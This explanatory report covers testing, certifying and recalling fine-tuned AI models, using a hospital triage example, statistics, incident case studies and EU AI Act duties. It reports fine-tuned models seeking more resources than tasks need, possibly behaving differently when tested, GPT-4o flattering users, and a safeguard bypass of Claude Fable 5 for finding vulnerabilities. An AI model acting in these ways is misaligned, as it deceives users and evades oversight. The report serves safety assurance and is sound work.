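The hospital's model runs at temperature zero, so two runs should agree almost exactly. If they don't, B should suspect C's service before the fine-tuning, because different servers might be running different configurations.

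The next step is to measure each kind of behaviour separately, because an overall score can hide a substantial change in one of them. In a preliminary experiment, Kaplan fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful medical advice and tested it on seven kinds of behaviour. The overall score fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise. But on questions about whether the model would seek more resources or access than its task needed, the share of acceptable answers fell by about 18 points. That figure was very uncertain because there were only about 25 questions of each kind. In a larger test with new questions, the share fell by 12 points.

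For the hospital, the separate measurements should include missed emergencies, false alarms and refusals to answer ordinary questions. B should also report misses separately for indirect descriptions of pain and for teenagers' messages.

Kaplan tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When 75% of the training answers were harmful, the fine-tuned model looked normal with reasoning on, giving harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions, but with reasoning off it gave harmful answers to 42%. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money. If B tested with reasoning on and C later turned it off, B's results would provide almost no information about the model that patients were using.

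Kaplan usually used another AI model to judge the answers. A judge with fixed biases can still measure change because its errors largely cancel when it scores both versions, unless the change lies entirely in something it can't detect. Most of the noise came from the tested models rather than the judge, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

Kaplan also advises fine-tuning once with any data that seems questionable and once without it, to separate the effect of that data from the effect of fine-tuning itself. B could do this before adding a public collection of medical answers to its training examples.

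The experiments used two small models and deliberately harmful data, so they don't show how much drift B should expect. The questions also looked like tests, so the method could fail on a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. The hospital can reduce this risk by using real patients' messages with identifying details removed.

### How many messages the test needs

Suppose that B fine-tunes the hospital's model again, on newer messages. It wants to know whether the share of missed emergencies has risen from 2% to 4%. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of emergency messages that B must send to each version:

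n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

- n is the number of messages per version.
- p₁ is the old miss rate, 0.02, and p₂ is the new rate that B wants to be able to detect, 0.04.
- z₁ is 1.96, which limits the chance of reporting a change when there is none to 5%.
- z₂ is 0.84, which gives the test 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real.

The first factor is 2.8², or 7.84. The bracket is 0.0196 + 0.0384 = 0.058, and the divisor is 0.02² = 0.0004, which gives about 1,140 messages for each version. The 2.8 also appears in Kaplan's rule that the smallest change a test can reliably detect is 2.8 times the test's *standard error*, the typical size of its random error.

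Smaller changes take far more messages.

| Change in the miss rate | Emergency messages per version |
|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | about 3,820 |
| 2% to 4% | about 1,140 |
| 2% to 6% | about 370 |
| 6% to 12%, for indirect descriptions of pain | about 350 |

The last row counts only messages that describe pain indirectly. B's earlier test had 150 of them, too few to detect even a doubling reliably.

With an 80% chance of detection, B would miss a real doubling one time in five, which is a lot for a fault that could kill someone. Raising that chance to 90% would take about 1,520 messages per version, which seems reasonable.

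B runs the test with 1,140 messages. The old version misses 23 emergencies (2.0%) and the new one misses 46 (4.0%). If fine-tuning had made no difference, a gap this large would occur about once in 200 tests. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 0.6 to 3.4 percentage points, so the new version is almost certainly worse. Its true miss rate is probably between 3% and 5%, clearly above the limit.

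The old version's 23 misses are just over 2%, but they are compatible with a true rate from about 1.3% to 3%, so they don't settle whether it meets the limit. A model can also pass by luck. One that misses 2.5% of emergencies would have about an 18% chance of passing a test that allowed 20 misses in 1,000. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate was below 2%, B would need no more than 14 misses in 1,140. The four organisations should therefore agree in advance whether the 2% limit applies to the share of emergencies missed in the test or to the true rate inferred from it.

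Zero misses in a smaller test of 300 emergency messages is good evidence that the model misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, but it does not show that the model misses none. A model that missed 1% would get a perfect score about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. A model that missed 0.5% would do so about 22% of the time.

A perfect score also doesn't show that the model is safe for every group of patients. If only 20 of the 300 messages described pain indirectly, and the model caught all 20, its true miss rate for such messages could still be as high as about 14%. A perfect score on messages from adults is no evidence of how well the model handles messages from teenagers.

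These calculations assume that each message is an independent example. If B wrote 190 messages and rephrased each one six ways, it would have 1,140 messages but much less information. In Kaplan's experiments, this kind of repetition multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, which could raise the required number of messages above 3,400.

Sending the same messages to both versions lets B compare them message by message, which removes some of the noise, so B could detect the same rise with fewer messages. Suppose both versions miss the same 15 emergencies, the old one misses 8 others, and the new one misses 31 others. B's engineers could also read the 31 newly missed messages to see what they have in common.

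### Safety checks by fine-tuning services

Some companies that fine-tune models for customers test the result before anyone can use it. According to its Azure documentation as of March 2025, Microsoft first screens the training examples. If they contain harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer receives a message naming the categories, such as violence or self-harm. After training, Microsoft tests the model for harmful responses before making it available for deployment. It also evaluates the safety of a partly trained model when a customer pauses a job and wants to use the version saved at that point.

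OpenAI runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, according to its *Safety checks*. In *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, a customer on OpenAI's forum describes three jobs in which training finished but the evaluation against OpenAI's usage policies then failed because of internal errors. Another customer reports, in the forum post *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, that a dataset that had once produced a passing model later produced a failing one with the same settings. A reply says that OpenAI had released an update to prevent the problem. These complaints show that a pass or a failure can depend on the state of the checking system as well as on the model, though two complaints are too few to show how common such failures are.

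B's model could pass checks like these and still miss 46 emergencies, because the checks screen for harmful content and policy breaches. The service might also reject genuine emergency messages that describe self-harm. If B then removed them from its training data, its model could handle such messages worse. B should therefore treat a pass as a condition for using the service and run its own test regardless.

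### Who tests and who signs

C is best placed to check that it is running the right model, and it can do so cheaply before each release. But C saves money by compressing the model, so B should repeat the check at times C can't predict.

B should design the test for missed emergencies, because it knows what its fine-tuning changed. It should run the test through C's live service as well as on its own computers, to catch faults in C's software. Someone other than the engineers who trained the model should approve the result, and B's sales staff should have no say in it.

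D should hold back some of the test messages so that B's engineers can't fit the model to all of them. D's nurses can label new messages each month, which also keeps the test similar to what patients write. A small hospital might not see 1,140 emergencies in a year, so several hospitals that use the same model could pool their messages or pay a shared tester.

The release needs two signatures because no single organisation can vouch for everything. C's release manager would certify that every server runs the approved files and settings. B's safety engineer would certify the test result, much as a named employee signs an aviation release certificate for a finished part. B's statement should give the usual details of the test, such as its date and exact configuration, along with the misses for each important group of messages, the smallest rise the test could reliably detect, who held the test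 messages, and whether reasoning was on.

D would then decide whether to accept the new baseline. It should not have to certify the model, because it can't inspect the weights or repeat B's training, but it can refuse a release whose test was too small. C's manager could truthfully sign for the newly fine-tuned version, since C is running exactly what B delivered, but B's engineer could not, because the model missed 46 emergencies and the limit is 22.

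## What happens when a model does not conform

Since adapter B's safety engineer can't sign for the retrained model, someone has to decide what to do with it and whom to tell. In quality management, a product that fails its specification is *nonconforming*, and the recorded decision on what to do with it is its *disposition*. For a language model, the nonconforming product is a version or a deployment rather than an individual reply.

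### When bad replies show a nonconforming model

A 2% limit allows some misses. If a patient's message about a stroke never reaches a nurse, hospital D should investigate, but the model may still meet its specification. D has to count misses to find out whether it does.

Suppose D's patients send 50 emergency messages a month. A model that misses 2% of them would miss one a month on average. By chance, it would miss three or more in about 8% of months, so treating three misses as a nonconformity would give roughly one false alarm a year. It would miss four or more in about 1.8% of months, or once in nearly five years. It would therefore be reasonable to treat the deployment as nonconforming after four misses in a month, until a test shows otherwise.

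That trigger is slow, however. A model that misses 4% of emergencies would reach four misses in only about 14% of months, so D would take seven months on average to detect it. D should also keep a running total of misses and compare it with other hospitals' totals.

Some faults show up in a single reply. If the model misses an emergency and then misses it again when the message is reworded ten different ways, the weakness is systematic. The deployment is nonconforming if D's log shows that an unapproved version answered a patient, even if the answer was good.

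### From discovery to correction

1. Identify the failure. Whoever finds it records the exact configuration, the messages involved and the safety property that failed.
2. Contain it. Host C keeps the version away from patients before anyone has established the cause. If patients are already using it, D's nurses read every message in the meantime.
3. Classify it by the worst harm it could plausibly cause. A model that sometimes answers in the wrong language is a nuisance, while one that overlooks strokes can kill.
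4. Decide on a disposition, and record who made the decision and why.
5. Notify everyone who has to act, with instructions that they can follow.
6. Trace other deployments that could have the same fault. These include copies of the version and also other models that share its training data, base model or serving software.
7. Correct the cause and verify the correction with a new test, preferably on messages that the engineers have not seen.

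Containment comes early because A, B and C may argue for weeks about who is at fault. Notification also has to happen before the cause is fully explained, so the steps will often overlap.

### Why the designer approves a concession

An aviation manufacturer that wants to use a bracket despite a misplaced hole needs a concession from the designer. EASA's *DOARI 2024-01 Consultation Paper* proposes a procedure for design organisations that receive such requests. The designer can accept the part as it is, reject it as scrap, or give instructions for restoring it, which may leave some of the deviation in place.

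EASA reasons that an accidental deviation can affect a part's fit, function or performance just as a deliberate design change can, so the designer should assess both similarly. Only the designer has the calculations to do so. If the deviation has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, the design organisation can approve it under its own authority. Major deviations normally need EASA's approval.

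The designer doesn't have to assess every deviation from scratch. It can reuse an earlier concession if the aircraft type, location and configuration match and the new deviation is no larger. It can show that its original calculations left enough margin. It can also give the producer a catalogue of deviations it has already assessed and approved.

The approved baselines that C may fall back on during an outage are a catalogue of this kind. Margins are harder to transfer to AI because B would have to test each deviation.

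A concession for a model also has wider effects than one for a bracket. The bracket goes into one aircraft, but every server runs a copy of the same model, so every patient is exposed to the deviation. The concession should therefore have an expiry date. D should also have to agree, because D's patients bear the risk and B saves money if D tolerates a weak model.

### What to do with a failed model

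| Disposition | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain | The training data caused the fault | It takes time and can damage something else |
| Attach a repair patch | Fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals | The model may refuse more harmless requests |
| Restrict use | The fault affects an identifiable group, such as teenagers | Somebody has to enforce the restriction |
| Accept for a limited time | The model narrowly fails and people can cover the gap | Temporary permission can become permanent |
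| Roll back | A recent change caused the fault | The old version's faults return |
| Withdraw | No available version is safe enough | D's nurses have to read every message |

The parties can combine these remedies. They might roll back immediately and restrict use for a week while they retrain. Retraining and patching both produce a new configuration, so B would have to repeat all its tests after either one.

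Repair patches are the newest of these options. Han and Takahashi, who audited the published Llama and Qwen models, built one that needs no training. They ran harmful and harmless prompts through the original safety-trained model and found the direction in its internal state that separates the two. They then changed the fine-tuned model's weights along that direction:

ΔW = λ v(vᵀW)

- W is one of the model's weight matrices, and ΔW is the change to it.
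- v is the safety direction, as a vector of length 1.
- λ is the strength of the patch.

The formula multiplies the part of each layer's output that lies along v by 1 + λ. The main results on small models used a λ of 0.2, which increased that part by 20%. Finding v took one or two minutes on one graphics processor, and the same patch works on any model fine-tuned from that base. An operator can detach the patch if it causes trouble.

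Han and Takahashi averaged four scores: safety, resistance to misuse in cyberattacks, willingness to answer harmless requests, and general ability. Fine-tuning had lowered the Llama group's average by 4.2 points, and the patch recovered about 2.3 of them, or 55%. The safety score rose by 8.5 points after a loss of 4.9, so the patched models were safer on average than the original. That gain would account for most of the overall recovery. The patch did little to restore general ability, which had fallen by 9.5 points, more than any other score.

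The loss was larger in the Qwen group, and the patch recovered about 36% of it, with sharper side effects. Those models had mainly become too reluctant to answer harmless requests, so strengthening their refusals did not address the main fault. Han and Takahashi did not test the patched models against attackers who adapt their prompts, and warn that publishing safety directions could help people who want to remove refusals.

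Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, trained a reusable patch instead. They deliberately weakened a copy of a safe model, then trained the patch to make the copy behave like the original again. They kept the patch only in layers that responded more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. To fit it to a newly fine-tuned model, they adjusted one number per layer, using a few examples.

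Across five models and four tasks, fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests that the models answered by an average of 7.7 percentage points. SafeGene then lowered it by 11.5 points, with almost no change in accuracy on the tasks. The reduction was 17.5 to 26 points for the smallest Qwen model but only 3 to 8 points for Llama-3-8B, which still answered 48% of the harmful requests on one benchmark after fine-tuning on one task.

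Both patches restore refusals, so neither fixes B's model, which fails to recognise emergencies. A stronger tendency to refuse might even make the model worse at handling a message about an overdose.

### The decision on the hospital's model

B's engineers read the 31 emergency messages that only the new version missed. In 24 of them, the patient asked for a repeat prescription and mentioned a new symptom in passing. B had added 600 recent messages to the training data and labelled them with an automatic rule that marked every prescription request as routine, and the model had learned to do the same.

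B then searched its records for other models trained on those 600 messages and found one that had been answering patients at an outpatient clinic for a week. The clinic's release test had used only 100 emergency messages, and the model had missed two. A model that misses 4% of emergencies has about a 23% chance of missing two or fewer out of 100.

Rolling D back to the old version might not solve the problem, because that version missed 23 emergencies in the same test, one more than the limit. In March it missed 19 of 1,000. If the two tests share no messages, the combined result is 42 misses in 2,140, or 1.96%, which is too close to the limit to show whether the old version meets it. If B kept testing until the old version passed, the pass would mean little, so B asks D for a concession instead.

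| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Nonconformity 3 | Retrained version missed 46 of 1,140 emergency messages; limit 22 |
| Found by | B's release test, June 8 |
| Containment | C blocked the version from all servers that patients use, June 8 |
| Class | Major, because a missed emergency can kill |
| Cause | 600 training messages with unreliable automatic labels |
| Other models affected | The clinic's; C rolled it back on June 8 |
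| Retrained version | Rejected; B will train a replacement on labels that nurses have checked |
| Old version (baseline 7) | Missed 23; D accepts it until July 10, provided that nurses also read every message that mentions pain |
| Informed | A, C, D and the clinic, June 8 |
| Signed | B's safety engineer and D's head of patient safety, June 10 |

The condition about pain covers indirect descriptions, which the old version is known to handle poorly. B's replacement misses only 17 of 1,140 new messages, so D approves it on June 30 and ends the concession early. If the replacement had failed too, D would have had to renew the concession openly or withdraw the model on July 10.

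### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

B caught its faulty version before D's patients used it, but OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025 and had to withdraw it. The update made the model *sycophantic*: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

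According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the first warning came before release, when some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. No release test measured sycophancy, but the automated tests looked good and a small group of users liked the update, so OpenAI launched it.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and it finished about 24 hours later, roughly five days after the rollout began.

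OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. A business that relied on ChatGPT that weekend could have noticed strange answers without knowing that the model had changed. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates, list their known limitations, and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good.

Testing changes one at a time can miss problems they cause together. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It initially assessed that together they had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

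OpenAI responded quickly mainly because it ran the model itself and still had the old version. It could not have done the same for copies running on other companies' computers.

### Anthropic's serving faults

A few months later, Anthropic took much longer to fix three faults in the software and servers that run its Claude models, not in the models' weights. The following sequence comes from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and its status notices.

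| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 5 | A routing error starts sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server |
| Early August | Users begin reporting worse answers |
| August 25–26 | Anthropic introduces two more faults, which disrupt how some models choose words |
| August 29 | A routine change to how Anthropic spreads traffic makes the routing error much more common |
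| August 31 | In the worst hour, the error affects 16% of Sonnet 4 requests |
| September 2–4 | Anthropic reverses one word-choice fault, begins reversing the other and deploys a routing fix |
| September 9 | A status notice describes two faults and calls them resolved |
| September 12 | Anthropic finds that one of those faults also affected another model, Opus 3 |
| September 16–18 | The routing fix finishes reaching Anthropic's own service, Google's cloud and then Amazon's |

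Users noticed the problem first. Anthropic initially could not distinguish their complaints from the usual ones, and it opened an investigation only in late August. Its benchmarks missed the fault, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the failures occurred. Those rules are good, but they make faults harder to diagnose, so reports that include an example are especially valuable.

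The fault also affected people unevenly, which the 0.8% average does not show. Once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too. One patient at hospital D could have received poor answers throughout a conversation while everyone else noticed nothing.

Users waited about five weeks for Anthropic to explain the fault in *Model output quality*, its notice of September 9, 2025. By Anthropic's later account, the routing fix did not fully reach its own platform until a week after that notice. Customers who used Claude through Amazon's Bedrock waited until September 18, though the error had affected at most 0.18% of their Sonnet 4 requests. A company that announces a fault is resolved should therefore say on which services it has checked the fix.

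One of the faults came from an earlier correction. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a bug that sometimes dropped the most probable word. It removed the workaround in August 2025, believing it had fixed the cause, and exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had been hiding. The last step of the procedure therefore requires a new test, even when the engineers are confident they have found the cause. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

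### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the dispute was over how serious a fault was. Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models and is one of its largest investors, found a way to bypass the safeguards of the newly released Claude Fable 5 and make it identify software vulnerabilities. According to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Then, on June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials and the Treasury secretary.

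The next day the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it had to cut off everyone. Herrera and Nolan report that both models were offline by 10 p.m. A company that knows who its customers are can contain a problem while cutting off fewer of them.

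Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass should not justify "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. A US government testing centre examined the safeguards, and general access resumed on July 1, nearly three weeks after the suspension.

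The two sides had no agreed scale for deciding whether the fault was minor or major, whereas aviation sets one in advance. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. A hospital's scale would need different criteria, such as how many patients a fault could affect before a nurse noticed.

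### Reports up the chain and instructions down it

In aviation law, rule 21.A.3A, as published by EASA, requires a producer that suspects a deviation in parts it has already released to tell the designer. The two must investigate together whether the deviation could be dangerous. The producer must also tell any other producer it supplied. If the deviation could make an aircraft unsafe, the producer must inform the authorities within 72 hours of identifying the danger. In its guidance, EASA asks for a follow-up within 30 days and, in principle, a full analysis within three months.

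The designer has to run a system for collecting reports and has to tell known operators how to use it. EASA also advises organisations to keep every safety report, because a report's significance may become clear only later. Nuclear suppliers have a similar duty to pass on deviations whose danger they can't judge.

An AI arrangement could copy most of this. When D finds a missed emergency, it should send B a report with the message number, the time, the configuration, what the model did and what it should have done. B would check whether it had caused the fault itself, and forward the report to A if the base model showed the same behaviour. A could then look for the pattern in other operators' reports.

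A *corrective instruction* goes from the developer to operators. It has to tell an operator whether it is affected and what to do, so a notice that "some users may experience reduced quality" is not enough. A useful instruction might read: "Version 3.2 overlooks strokes described without medical terms. Operators that sort patients' messages must have a person read them by 6 p.m. today, install version 3.3 within five days, and confirm when they have done both." The developer should follow up with any operator that doesn't reply.

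### Reporting incidents to governments

AI laws already set deadlines for some reports, counted roughly from when the company learns of the incident.

| Law | Who reports | Main incidents covered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, to a national authority | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
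| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The developer, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; the Code of Practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, to the state's emergency services office | Catastrophic harm, and death or injury after a loss of control or unauthorised access to the weights | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
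| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Large developers of such models, to a state office | Largely the same as in California | 72 hours |

The EU's high-risk rules will have little practical effect before December 2027. Once they apply, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and the authorities. A provider that finds that its system does not conform must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it and inform deployers. If a hospital's model counts as a medical device, the reporting rules for devices largely apply instead.

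These duties would cover only part of what the hospital needs. If a patient died because the model missed an emergency, B might have to report it within 10 days under the EU rules, but a single death would normally fall outside the California and New York laws. If missed emergencies rose from 2% to 4% but had not yet hurt anyone, the rise might not count as a serious incident under any of these laws. The reports go mainly to governments, so another hospital using A's model might not hear about the problem. The arrangement itself therefore has to cover near misses and warnings between companies.

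### A developer with no return channel

On February 28, 2026, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 120 children, according to Amnesty International. US Central Command was using the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir that uses Claude and other AI tools to propose and rank targets. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that the company had no access to that information.

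It is unknown whether Claude contributed to this strike, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. But if Claude had misread an outdated record of the building, Anthropic wouldn't be able to see the error, so it couldn't investigate it, correct it, or warn other customers who use the model to interpret old records.

Amodei also said he thought the operators had obeyed Anthropic's principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web objects that he couldn't know this without knowing how they used the model. The objection is sound, because a condition of use gives a developer very little assurance if nobody reports whether operators follow it.

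Armed forces have stronger reasons for secrecy than hospitals do, and no military will send its targeting records to a software company. But staff with security clearance might be able to examine the records on the military's premises and tell the developer only whether its model contributed to an error and what kind of error it was. The military and the developer would have to agree on this before an incident, since afterwards each has reasons to say little.

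### Why published weights cannot be recalled

Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline in under five hours because the weights were on servers that it or its partners controlled. If A had published its weights, it could delete the download page in minutes, but that would only stop new downloads from that page. Every existing copy would keep working, including those on computers with no internet connection, and anyone with a copy could upload it elsewhere.

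When operators fine-tune a faulty model, compress it or merge it with other models, the new file has a different hash, so a search for the original file would not find it. Most models on Hugging Face don't name a base model that would help the developer trace them. Withdrawing the licence might make further use unlawful, but existing copies would still run.

Recalls of physical products are imperfect too, since some owners never return a faulty car. But a carmaker can usually find most of its cars through registration records, and nobody can keep using a copy of a car that has been returned.

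A can still reduce the harm. It can publish a corrected version, mark the old one as faulty, and ask the large hosts and model-sharing sites to remove it. It can warn operators who registered for fault notices. If it signs its models, it can publish a list of withdrawn signatures, and hosts that check the list will refuse to load those files. These measures all depend on others' cooperation, so A has to find serious faults before it publishes the weights. B and C are better placed to deal with a fault in the hospital's model, because C can remove the faulty version from its own servers as long as D's nurses are ready to read the messages themselves.

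## Who is responsible in law after a modification

A company that changes an AI model can unintentionally take on the original developer's legal duties. Under the EU's AI Act, this can happen when a company puts an AI system to a high-risk use or heavily retrains a general-purpose model. Liability law determines whether the company must also compensate anyone harmed, such as an injured patient.

### Three ways to become the provider

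Most of the Act's duties for a high-risk system fall on its *provider*, the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider must manage risks, show that the system is accurate enough, and, before selling it, complete a *conformity assessment*, a check against the Act's requirements. Adapter B would be the provider of the hospital's system under this definition, because B built and sells it. The Act lists triage of patients in emergency healthcare as a high-risk use, and this could well cover a model that decides which messages a nurse sees.

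Article 25 covers everyone else. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the European Commission's copy of the amended text, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider if it does one of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service
- makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk
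- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The parties can allocate the duties differently by contract only in the first of these cases. If hospital D put its own name on B's assistant, D would take over B's duties unless the two had agreed otherwise. D could also become a provider without changing any weights, by licensing a general-purpose chatbot and instructing it to sort emergency messages.

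The second event depends on what "substantial" means. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that a change is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. The changed system then needs a new conformity assessment. Suppose B's assessment covered only 8-bit weights, and host C, to save memory, served a 4-bit copy that missed more emergencies. C could then become the provider of a high-risk medical system.

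Planned changes don't count as substantial modifications under the EU AI Act, so a provider can reduce later work by describing more of them in its first assessment, much as a US device manufacturer does in a predetermined change control plan. The Act has a similar exemption for systems that continue to learn in use, as long as the provider has assessed and documented the changes in advance.

In Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a high-risk system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer then uses the system to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos, that is probably a substantial modification. The answer is much less clear if the retailer only extends the system to all its vacancies, retrains it on the past year's applications, or lowers the shortlist cut-off through a menu that the vendor supplied. The vendor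 might also replace the underlying language model with a newer version, which could change the system's accuracy more than anything the retailer did.

Under EU guidance on product rules, a company need not retest the aspects of a product that a substantial modification did not affect. This helps with a machine that has a new guard rail but rarely with a fine-tuned model, because testing is the only way to find out what fine-tuning changed.

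In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Its score influences a second system, which suggests doses of anaesthetic, and a third, which sets the threshold for alarms on the ward. A fourth uses the third's output to help allocate beds. The first vendor releases an update, within its approved plan, that makes its scores more accurate for elderly patients. The dosing and alarm systems now receive scores unlike those their vendors tested them on, and may perform worse. No vendor has made a substantial modification, so none has to repeat its assessment. The hospital would need each vendor to warn it about updates that change what a score means, even if the law treats those updates as routine.

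### What the first provider owes the new one

When one of the three events occurs, the original provider stops being the provider of that particular system but must cooperate closely with the new one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, spells out what this includes where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
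- known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

Developers of general-purpose models must give certain information to those who adapt them, but the required list omits known failures. A duty to disclose those failures is considerably better. Under such a duty, if developer A sold a general-purpose assistant and B turned it into a triage system, A would have to tell B that the assistant overlooks indirect descriptions of pain.

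A can avoid the duty, however, by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. One sentence in its terms of use might be enough. If B ignored that sentence, it would still become the provider, with all of a provider's duties but no right to A's help. The exclusion is fair to a developer that does not want hospitals as customers, but a developer could abuse it by advertising to hospitals and excluding them in the small print. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, a restriction in the terms of use is not sufficient if the product's marketing promotes high-risk uses. The same reasoning ought to apply to the exclusion.

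The duty to cooperate is also limited to companies that put an AI *system* on the market. If A supplied only a model and B built the system around it, B would be the system's first provider and A would be a supplier, to which a different paragraph applies.

### The written agreement with suppliers

The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it, covering the information, technical access and other help that the supplier will give. B would need one with A for the model and probably one with C for the hosting. This is the closest that EU law comes to requiring an arrangement like aviation's, but it does not require B to give A anything, such as reports of missed emergencies.

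Suppliers that make tools, services, processes or components publicly available under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the agreement requirement, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. So even if A had published its weights, and was therefore exempt from giving B the standard documentation, it could still need an agreement with B. It is unclear how A would sign one with a company that had only downloaded the weights.

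The 2026 amendment also made breaches of the cooperation and agreement rules punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. Both parties have the duty, so B could in principle be fined because A refused to sign. A regulator would have to look at who had obstructed the agreement to avoid fining the weaker party for its lack of bargaining power.

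Article 25 envisages an agreement between two companies that deal with each other, but B might get A's model through a cloud company and have no contract with A. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) compares two solutions. B could sign an agreement with every supplier, however remote, or only with its direct suppliers, each of which would collect the necessary information from its own suppliers. Schnurr prefers the second, because a provider can't sign an agreement with a company it can't identify, and a supplier may not know that its product has ended up in a high-risk system. An extreme case is a web search service that an AI agent consults while working.

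Schnurr would also limit the legal duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider for the high-risk system, and would let suppliers rule out high-risk uses. That would protect small suppliers from obligations they never expected. But Schnurr acknowledges that the Act largely leaves open what A would owe the cloud company, so A might never pass the information on. EU drug law handles the same problem more firmly, by giving the company that certifies a medicine access to every contract in the chain. Schnurr's publisher, the think tank CERRE, received support for the series from members including Apple and Microsoft, which would often be the suppliers in such agreements. The paper presents its views as the author's own.

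On Schnurr's reading, B may request only the information it needs to meet a specific legal duty, and it may ask for more about inputs that have more influence on the system's risks. A base model influences almost all of those risks, so B would have a strong claim to A's results on emergency messages, though A could still invoke trade secrets.

The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements but does not have to, and Schnurr still treated them as a future possibility in June 2026. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are separate from these terms and are meant for public authorities that buy high-risk systems. The Commission describes the clauses as a working document and not its official position. A public hospital could use them in its contract with B, but they do not determine what B can require from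 A.

Guidance is also incomplete. In June, the AI Office was developing guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification. The Commission has consulted on a separate draft about which systems are high-risk but, according to Legal 500, had not adopted the final version by November 20. For now, B and A have to write their own terms and guess how a regulator will interpret them.

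### When the duties apply

Article 25 is not yet in force. The 2026 amendment postponed it along with the other high-risk duties, mainly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of those standards, on quality management, had been published by then.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers, for newly released models |
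| August 2, 2026 | The Commission can fine those providers |
| August 2, 2027 | The same duties, for models released before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and emergency triage |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The date for the hospital's system would therefore depend on whether it counts as a listed use or as part of a regulated medical device. The dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the remaining standards are late again.

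If B puts its system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules will apply only once B significantly changes the design, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. This gives B an incentive to launch early and leave the design alone, which is bad for a safety product because B might put off a correction that could bring the system under the rules.

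Model providers can now be fined, but the AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Office expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fail.

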